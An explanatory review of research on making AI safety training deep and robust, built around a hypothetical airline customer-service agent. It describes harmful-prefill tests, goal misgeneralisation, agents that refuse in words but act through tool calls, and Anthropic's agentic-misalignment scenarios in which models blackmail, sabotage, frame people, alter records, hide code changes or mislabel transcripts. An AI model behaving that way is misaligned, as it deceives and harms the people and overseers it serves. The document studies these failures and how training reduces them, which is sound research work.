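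The measurements described so far come from open models with roughly seven to nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems. The method practically requires open models, because it needs both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and companies with closed models seldom release either. Divergence is also an indirect measure, since it shows only that training changed the predictions at some position, and the change could be to punctuation. The rates of harmful answers are therefore better evidence than the divergence curves.

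A model with shallow safety behaviour may still hold the information that its answer has gone wrong, even if that information hardly affects its next word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. This signal is strong only at the markers that open the assistant's turn, and weak at the ordinary words of the answer.

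For the airline, the biggest gap is that all this evidence concerns refusals in chat. Most of the airline's rules don't call for a refusal in the first sentence. An agent can greet a customer properly, look up the booking and only then promise a discount that doesn't exist. These studies don't show whether training on such rules is equally shallow, and whether trained refusals carry over from chat to agents is a separate problem. Developers could test the depth of training directly by starting the agent's reply with the first half of an invented discount offer, then recording how often it corrects itself and after how many tokens. Repeating this for each rule, on current models, would show developers where their training stops working.

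### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Training can also shape the reasoning that many models write out before answering. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant written policy, then produces its reasoning and an answer. The model in training learns to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone. The airline could do this with its refund rules. *STAR-1* (2025) sorts harmful requests into eight categories and attaches a policy to each. It draws a final training set of about 1,000 examples from the resulting 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy.

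*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models generally follow written specifications better than models that answer directly. Training a model to reason about safety also seems to affect its whole response. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a model trained this way differed greatly from its base model throughout its reasoning and answers on safety questions, but stayed close to it on general ones.

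Reasoning about safety doesn't guarantee a safe answer, though. When Bach and colleagues tested Qwen-3-8B on 384 harmful requests with harmful text already in place, it discussed safety explicitly in 145 answers, but 136 of those were still harmful. After their additional training, it discussed safety explicitly in 231 answers, of which 35 were harmful. The usual training target may be part of the problem. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the prevailing approach as aiming only at a safe final answer, and that target doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

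An early decision can also remain a weak point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The trained model's predictions differ from the base model's at every position, but when the researchers overwrote the decision, replies became safer or less safe to match the new one. Training had made the reply itself harder to redirect, but its safety still depended heavily on a few tokens near the start. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour that remains after this kind of training to the base model, which suggests starting safety training earlier.

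### Putting safety into pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested removing harmful text from the pretraining data, using an artificial world of invented facts about drugs and their effects. Text saying that a drug causes heart failure counted as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects, while text answering the question of which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. After the researchers removed all the harmful text, the models could still work out the harmful answers from the harmless facts. The researchers started each reply for the models with either a "safe" label or just the word "the", and with the opening that produced more harmful answers, the models answered harmfully 30.6% of the time. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings instead of removing it led to a higher rate, 43.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome almost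 eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Li and colleagues kept the harmless facts in the pretraining text and inserted a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage. The model learns to produce these verdicts as it writes and to stop after an "unsafe" one. In the artificial world, harmful answers fell to 7.6%, and accuracy on legitimate questions was 75.0%.

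A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of real web text with safety verdicts added, caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned the verdicts only in post-training. It also raised more false alarms: 5.1% of the answers it flagged were safe, compared with 2.3% for the other model. The advantage in resisting harmful openings held in models of up to 4 billion weights, which is still small by current standards. The verdicts came from a small classifier, so the model probably inherits the classifier's mistakes.

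Later fine-tuning can still erode the behaviour. Harmless fine-tuning left the rate of harmful answers at zero when the developer controlled the process and mixed in about 30 of the original training examples. The rate rose to 20.75% without these protections, which nobody can enforce once the weights are public.

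## Making trained behaviour hold in new contexts

Suppose the airline's agent follows its six rules in test conversations that come from the same collection as its training examples. Customers will make requests unlike any in that collection, and the agent may not follow the rules when they do. Such a difference between the situations in a model's training or tests and those it encounters in use is called distribution shift.

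### Six kinds of shift

Let x be a request together with everything else the agent can see, and y the right response to it. Training and test examples follow a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), and real use follows another distribution, Q. There is a shift whenever P ≠ Q. The expected error of an agent f on P is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where ℓ is the cost of responding f(x) when y was right. A held-out test, which uses examples set aside before training, estimates R_P. The airline's losses depend on R_Q.

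Some shifts change only the mix of familiar requests. For example, the agent might make errors on 0.1% of English requests and 2% of Portuguese ones. If the Portuguese share rises from 1% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 0.12% to 0.29%. The airline could have calculated that from its test results, but it can't calculate the error rate for situations its tests never contained. A general-purpose model encounters at least six kinds of such situations.

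| What is new | Example for the airline agent |
|---|---|
| Topic | A customer asks whether a sedated dog may travel in the cabin |
| Task | The airline lets the agent rebook whole tour groups, which it has never done |
| Language | A customer writes in Hausa, or switches between Spanish and English |
| Tools and scaffold | In a new booking system, "cancel" takes effect at once, without a confirmation step |
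| Length | After eighty messages about a six-flight trip, the agent loses track of which price the customer accepted |
| The world | A court ruling changes when passengers are owed compensation |

A change in the world differs from the other five cases because it can change the right answer, y, while the input, x, stays the same. Training done before the ruling could not have taught the agent the new answer, so rule 4 requires the agent to rely on the airline's current documents. In the other five cases, the right behaviour often follows from rules the agent has already learned, so better training could in principle help.

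### Same test score, different behaviour

Held-out tests are a poor guide to new contexts partly because many different models can pass them equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return any of these models. Researchers already knew that neural networks have many equally good solutions, and D'Amour and colleagues traced failures in deployment to this.

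One of their examples, an epidemic, illustrates the problem. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. This rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). Early case counts therefore can't distinguish the two epidemics, even though about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first, compared with about 4.5% at the peak of the second.

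Neural networks that perform almost identically on ordinary test data can differ more on altered data. In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger model trained on far more data reached 55.5% on pixelated images, but its accuracy on low-contrast images varied more between runs than the smaller model's did.

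Language models showed the same pattern. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds, and used them to rate how similar two sentences were. Every version's ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the versions' gender associations for occupations and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

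If the airline fine-tunes its agent twice and keeps the version with the slightly better test score, that version may therefore be hardly more likely than the other to work better with the new booking system. To find out which does, the airline would have to test both on that system or a good imitation of it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Agents can also fail by keeping their skills in a new setting but using them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random instead, the agent still dodged the obstacles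 competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as the case where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but scores badly because it appears to pursue a different reward. They argue that this requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions.

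The airline's agent could go wrong in the same way. If every customer in the training data who mentioned an illness was owed a refund, the agent might learn to refund anyone who mentions an illness instead of checking the fare rules, and it would still pass any test with the same pattern.

A raw success rate can make the failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident.

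Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The original training levels had also varied a great deal, in everything except the position of the coin. Variation helped when it separated the intended goal from its substitute, and a developer can add that kind of variation only after thinking of the substitute.

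These agents were small networks that learned from pixels, and nobody could tell them what the coin was for. Ambiguous training data also cause trouble for language models, as the cheese experiment described below shows, although being able to read instructions ought to help them.

### Why safe behaviour may transfer worse than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them. Their argument casts doubt on a conclusion one might draw from CoinRun, that enough variety in training makes trained behaviour hold in new contexts.

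Suppose one customer asks an agent to move a flight to Tuesday and another asks for Wednesday. An agent that ignored safety would do nearly the same thing for both. But if the Wednesday route connects through a country where the passenger needs a transit visa, the safe action is to stop and ask. Here, a small change in the task changes the safe action much more than it changes what an agent that ignored safety would do.

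The Lipschitz constant measures this steepness. For a function f, it is the largest possible value of

(distance between f(a) and f(b)) ÷ (distance between a and b)

over all pairs of inputs. If the constant is L and the nearest training task is at distance d, an agent that just repeats its answer from that task is off by at most L × d. To guarantee the same accuracy on a function ten times as steep, training tasks have to lie ten times as close together. If tasks vary along three dimensions, that takes roughly a thousand times as many.

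Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a system whose state x changes according to

next x = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is a matrix Q that sets how heavily each deviation from the target counts. The best action is a matrix K(Q) times the state. K_unsafe is the best choice when nothing needs guarding against, and K_safe is the best choice against the worst disturbance within a limit. Under several technical conditions,

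Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the present state carries over into the next, R sets the penalty for acting, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the extremes of A, B and R line up. The factor c can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below one. With values from the researchers' simulations (‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, α = 0.9), c is 0.243/‖A‖. For ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe map is therefore at least 4.9 times as steep. For ‖A‖ = 0.3, c is 0.8 and the theorem does not guarantee that the safe map is steeper. In the simulations, the safe map was still consistently steeper, even when the technical conditions failed.

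The researchers then trained agents to imitate two teachers, one that took safety into account and one that ignored it, and compared the errors on new tasks. They did this in three settings:

- In linear control, the setting of the theorem, the safe teacher prepares for the worst disturbance.
- A simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, flies to a target position. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes, and another withstands gusts of up to a fifth of the drone's weight.
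- A language model with about a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B, creates and updates customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven written safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data. The model trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six others.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
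| Linear control | Ignores safety | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands gusts | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

For control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the agent's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of actions that don't exactly match the teacher's. In each setting, the agents learned to imitate both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents with the safe teacher did clearly worse than those with the other teacher.

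### Does a proof about linear control bear on language models?

The proof applies to them only loosely. It requires a measure of distance between tasks, which is easy to define for matrices but has no agreed definition for written requests. Steepness is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The rule "Pass any refund above €500 to staff" is infinitely steep at €500, because one extra cent changes the right action, yet it is about the easiest rule on the airline's list. A steep function is hard to learn from scattered examples unless the learner can represent the rule behind it. Slutzky and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, which is to learn representations of tasks and safety that make the relation between them simpler.

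The customer-records experiment is more relevant, and its gap is far smaller. The safe teacher's error on new tasks was about 120 times the other teacher's in linear control, six to eight times for the quadcopter, and one and a half times for customer records. Even the last figure may overstate the difference, because a sensible warning in slightly different words counted as an error. The student, a small model, was also never given the seven rules and had to infer them from demonstrations, whereas an airline would write its rules into the agent's instructions. Repeating the comparison with the rules given to the student would be inexpensive and informative.

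The theorem offers a plausible reason why safety might lag behind skill, and the language-model result is modest evidence that it does. Neither shows that better training couldn't close the gap. The researchers' practical advice is sound either way. A developer who has shown that an agent can do new tasks, or that it is safe on familiar ones, still has to test whether it does the new tasks safely.

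### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The most direct evidence concerns the move from chat to tool use, where safety training has often failed to hold. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied standard training from human feedback to a model that had picked up harmful tendencies. According to the summary in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026), the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The paper also cites two studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents.

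Models sometimes refuse a request in text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same turn. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found such cases in all six models they tested, and 219 remained when system prompts stressed safety. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of harmful search calls by open-weight models came with a written refusal. An airline agent with this fault could tell a customer that the fare isn't refundable and pay the refund anyway, and a reviewer who read only the agent's messages would miss the error.

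*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. Models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so something else about having tools must also contribute. Shallow safety training might be one factor, since it mostly affects the first words of a reply and a tool call needn't begin with those words.

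Questionnaires are an even weaker guide. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four ways in which an agent's position differs: it gets long and messy inputs, can take many more actions, has to respond to the results of earlier steps, and has a scaffold that adds planning and memory. Almost any model will answer no when asked whether it should refund a non-refundable ticket, but an airline's agent has to notice one fare code in a page of booking data, perhaps thirty messages into a conversation. Long conversations also add errors, because models make more mistakes once their earlier replies contain some. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give good reasons why answers and actions could differ, but they acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary, and they don't show how often the two differ in ordinary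 work.

At Anthropic, at least, much of the cause was a gap in the training environments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness environments for the Claude 4 models were chats without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used Claude for chat. Like the CoinRun levels, the environments varied in many respects, but they hardly varied in whether Claude had tools, which later mattered.

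Other companies' scaffolds are harder to cover in training. Once a model is on sale, anyone can connect it to software its developer has never seen, and training the model in one scaffold does not show how it will behave in another.

### Safety across languages

Ordinary users can put a model in a new context just by writing in the language they normally use. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of languages with little text available for training. In one from 2023, GPT-4's safeguards failed for 79% of harmful requests in such languages and for under 15% in widely used ones. Another study, which considered accidental exposure as well as deliberate attempts, found that users of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content.

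The most striking figures come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to how large the gap is in today's leading models. There is newer evidence that it hasn't closed everywhere. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, presented toxic local products as safe when it answered in Hausa. Mixing languages in one message, which is how people talk in much of Africa, also weakens safeguards.

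Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven pretraining data, too few preference ratings from native speakers, and poor transfer of what models learn about safety in English to other languages. Many tests are translated from English, so they miss locally specific harms, and some harmful meanings change in translation.

The obvious fix is to add training data in each language, and the quality of that data seems to matter more than the quantity. For Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. For Singlish, the English-based mixed language of Singapore, local examples improved a content filter, but simple machine translation of training data made it worse. Yet for detecting toxic text in low-resource languages, translating the text into English first usually worked better than using a multilingual classifier. The two translation findings are compatible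 if translation preserves the plain meaning of most messages but loses local usage. An airline might therefore translate Hausa requests before filtering them, but it would still need Hausa speakers to write test cases for its baggage rules.

### Varying the training, and teaching the reasons

The best evidence that training can carry over to new contexts comes from Anthropic's work on a test it calls agentic misalignment. The test places a model in a fictional company, where it can discover that it could protect its goals by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions, averaged over three scenarios, after different kinds of extra training.

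The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using added instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values and obligations, and removed those instructions before training. In these answers, the assistant's actions were just as acceptable as before, but it also gave its reasons. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

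A very different set of examples worked equally well. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant answered in line with Claude's constitution. The examples included no tools and no scenarios that gave the AI itself an incentive to misbehave, yet they brought misbehaviour down to about 1% with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Most of the benefit came from having a model reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. Chat training can therefore carry over to agents, and it probably failed to do so before more because of what the chats taught than because they lacked tools.

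More varied training environments also helped, though less. Kutasov and colleagues took existing chat environments and added tool descriptions, which the model never needed, and more varied system prompts. Scores on the agentic tests then improved somewhat faster during training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

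Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer an explanation for why reasons help. They first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained why the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed the cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were consistent with both values, as the CoinRun levels were with both goals, and the documents determined which value each copy learned.

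In two open models, the same method reduced agentic misalignment from 68% to 5% (Qwen2.5-32B) and from 54% to 7% (Qwen3-32B). Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning, similar to deliberative alignment, reduced it to 48% and 14%. The method's advantage shrank as fine-tuning data increased. With the most data, Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate fell close to zero with or without the documents, provided that the fine-tuning examples included reasoning.

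Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. Qwen2.5-32B misused a rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases when trained on rules alone, 12% when more detailed sub-rules were added, and 2% when explanations of each rule's purpose were added. This favours Anthropic's approach to specifications over a pure rulebook, although both additions improved behaviour overall. For the airline, it suggests explaining in rule 6 that customers who believe a change has gone through will stop checking and may miss their flight.

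These are large effects, but the evidence is narrow. Both studies involve Anthropic, share several researchers, and rely on the same family of dramatic tests, which a model might recognise as tests. Neither study measured whether a model that knows the reason for a refund rule applies the rule better to an unfamiliar fare. On a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, which should worry any company that gives its agent a brand name.

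### No advance warning

No method yet lets developers predict which shifts will break a trained behaviour, so they find out by trying new situations. The usual response to a failure, training on similar scenarios, can make the next failure harder to see. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. Performance on the test no longer indicated how the model would behave elsewhere. After further progress on those scenarios, Anthropic explored other simulated deployments and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

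Developers can get partial warning that trained behaviour won't hold in a new context by repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds and looking for situations where the resulting models act differently. D'Amour and colleagues found that models for detecting eye disease performed similarly on images from four familiar types of camera but differed on a fifth. This method would catch behaviour that the training data left to chance, but not a failure like the one in CoinRun, where agents trained with different seeds consistently ran past the coin.

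Steepness might be another signal, if someone found a useful way to measure how far apart two written tasks are. Researchers could test any such signal by using it to rank new tools, languages and tasks by how likely each is to make the agent break a given rule, and publishing the ranking before running the agent.

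## Measuring consistency and sensitivity to small changes

To tell whether a new booking system has changed its agent's behaviour, the airline has to know how much that behaviour varies when nothing changes. If the agent pays a refund correctly before the switch and gets an identical one wrong after it, the new system may be at fault, or the agent may already have been getting that request wrong half the time. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

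### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose the airline runs two agents many times on each of ten tasks. Agent A always completes eight tasks and never completes the other two. Agent B completes each task 80% of the time. Both agents are 80% accurate.

Researchers tell such agents apart by looking at repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success rate p and independent attempts,

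pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent's score on a test is the average of p, its success rate on each task. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the same tasks. The value of (2p − 1)² is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one it passes half the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
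| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The averaging across tasks has to come last. Raising A's overall accuracy to the fifth power would give 0.33, the same as for B, so a published accuracy figure alone isn't enough to calculate pass^k.

The airline would rather have A, because it can send the two tasks that A never completes to staff and leave the other eight to the agent. B might fail on any request, so there is no particular kind the airline can send to staff instead.

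### Systematic and variable errors

The failure rate of a task divides into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (1 − p)² is the systematic part, which statisticians call squared bias, and p(1 − p) is the variable part, or variance. Averaged over the ten tasks, A's 20% failure rate is entirely systematic, while B's is 4 percentage points systematic and 16 variable. Dividing the variable part by the total failure rate gives the chance that a new attempt succeeds after a failed one, which is 0 for A and 80% for B.

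Running an agent again repeats its systematic errors, so fixing them requires better training, instructions or information. Variable errors occur when an agent can do a task but sometimes fails. Another attempt may help, but only if there is a way to check whether the result is correct. Programmers can run software tests on each attempt, but incorrect refunds are harder to detect because they look much like correct ones.

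### Twelve scores for an agent

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and process control. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Action mix | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often they use each kind of action |
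| Consistency | Action order | 1 − (edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's ÷ length of the longer list), averaged over pairs of runs |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
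| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
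| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no constraint |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity among runs that break one |

The action-mix row measures difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two runs use each kind of action in the same proportion.

An example shows why the mix and the order of actions need separate scores. In one run, an airline agent verifies the customer, opens the booking, searches for flights, asks for agreement and makes the change. In another, it opens the booking before verifying the customer and then continues as before. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix score is 1. Two of the five positions differ, so the order score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Both runs end with the right flight, but in the second the agent opened the booking before confirming the customer's identity.

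A resources score of 0.61 means that the standard deviation of cost, time and other resource measures is about half their mean. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make budgeting very hard.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and the predictability score is just the Brier score.

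### The tests on GAIA and τ-bench

The researchers evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and each has a single short answer. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an airline's AI customer service agent to change or cancel bookings, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

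The protocol called for five runs of every task with nothing changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o also reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. Other runs added tool faults or changed formats. For example, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" under a differently spelled label. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

The team's online dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), has the results. Scores for three of the newest models come from its sections *Provider* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and their GAIA scores come from *Benchmark*.

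| Score | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 62.8% | 76.2% | 79.2% |
| Overall reliability | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Action mix | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
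| Action order | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Resources | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Faults | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Prompt | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
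| Safety | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most accurate model isn't always the most reliable one. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more of the τ-bench tasks than GPT-5.5 but lost about a sixth of its accuracy when the instructions were reworded, while GPT-5.5 lost none. Every model in the table also varied more in the order of its actions than in the mix of actions it took. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern across the study and call it "what but not when".

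### How much has reliability improved?

The main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but, according to the dashboard, no more reliable.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though here too accuracy improved faster than reliability.

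Part of reliability's lag behind accuracy comes from the scale used to measure it. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest model to 80.0% for the strongest, but overall reliability only ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. A model that fails five tasks in six still gets 0.69, largely because it fails consistently and because tool faults and changed formats hardly lower its accuracy. The best result closes 76% of the gap between the worst result and a perfect score for accuracy, and 58% for reliability, so reliability is still behind, but by less than a graph of the raw scores suggests.

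The τ-bench results allow a more direct check. All the percentages for the 26-task set correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 78, which suggests that the researchers ran each task three times rather than five. If so, every task with mixed results has a consistency of 1/9, and the number of such tasks can be calculated from the published scores. The table below gives that number for GPT-5.5 and for two older models, whose scores come from *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

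| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Successful runs, of 78 | 16 | 47 | 62 |
| Tasks completed in all three runs, of 26 | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Chance that a new attempt succeeds after a failure | 11% | 19% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 completed many more of the 26 tasks on every attempt than GPT-5.2, which came out only four months earlier. The number of tasks with mixed results barely changed, because most of the improvement came from tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed and GPT-5.5 always completed. As a result, a larger share of the remaining failures are inconsistent. With so few tasks, the difference between five and seven mixed ones could easily be chance, but the increase in tasks completed every time is less likely to be.

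On this benchmark, agents have become much more dependable for their users, even though the scores, which try to leave capability out, have risen only slightly. The agents are still far from the airline's targets. GPT-5.5 completed about seven in ten tasks on all three runs, and it broke one of the constraints in 5 of 78 runs.

### Why the same request can give different results

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input ought to produce the same output.

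Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero where they could, and results still varied. They cite *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, and point to the arithmetic on the servers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With rounding to three significant digits,

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010,

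because 1,004 rounds down each time while 1,008 rounds up. Real servers keep more digits, but they do billions of such additions. They also process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

These differences are tiny and usually don't change the output. But when two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding difference can put one ahead of the other, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. For an agent, the token might be the first word of a web search, and a different word there could lead to different pages and a different answer.

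The study's consistency scores combine variation from rounding with variation from other sources. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran them at the providers' default settings, which may include random sampling. The web also changes between runs of GAIA, and the simulated customer in τ-bench can phrase its replies differently.

A company could remove the rounding differences by making its servers add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, though this would probably make them slower. Testing and debugging would be easier because engineers could reproduce a failure exactly. Customers would benefit less, because two people with the same problem almost never write the same message, and a perfectly repeatable agent can still refund one and refuse the other because of their wording.

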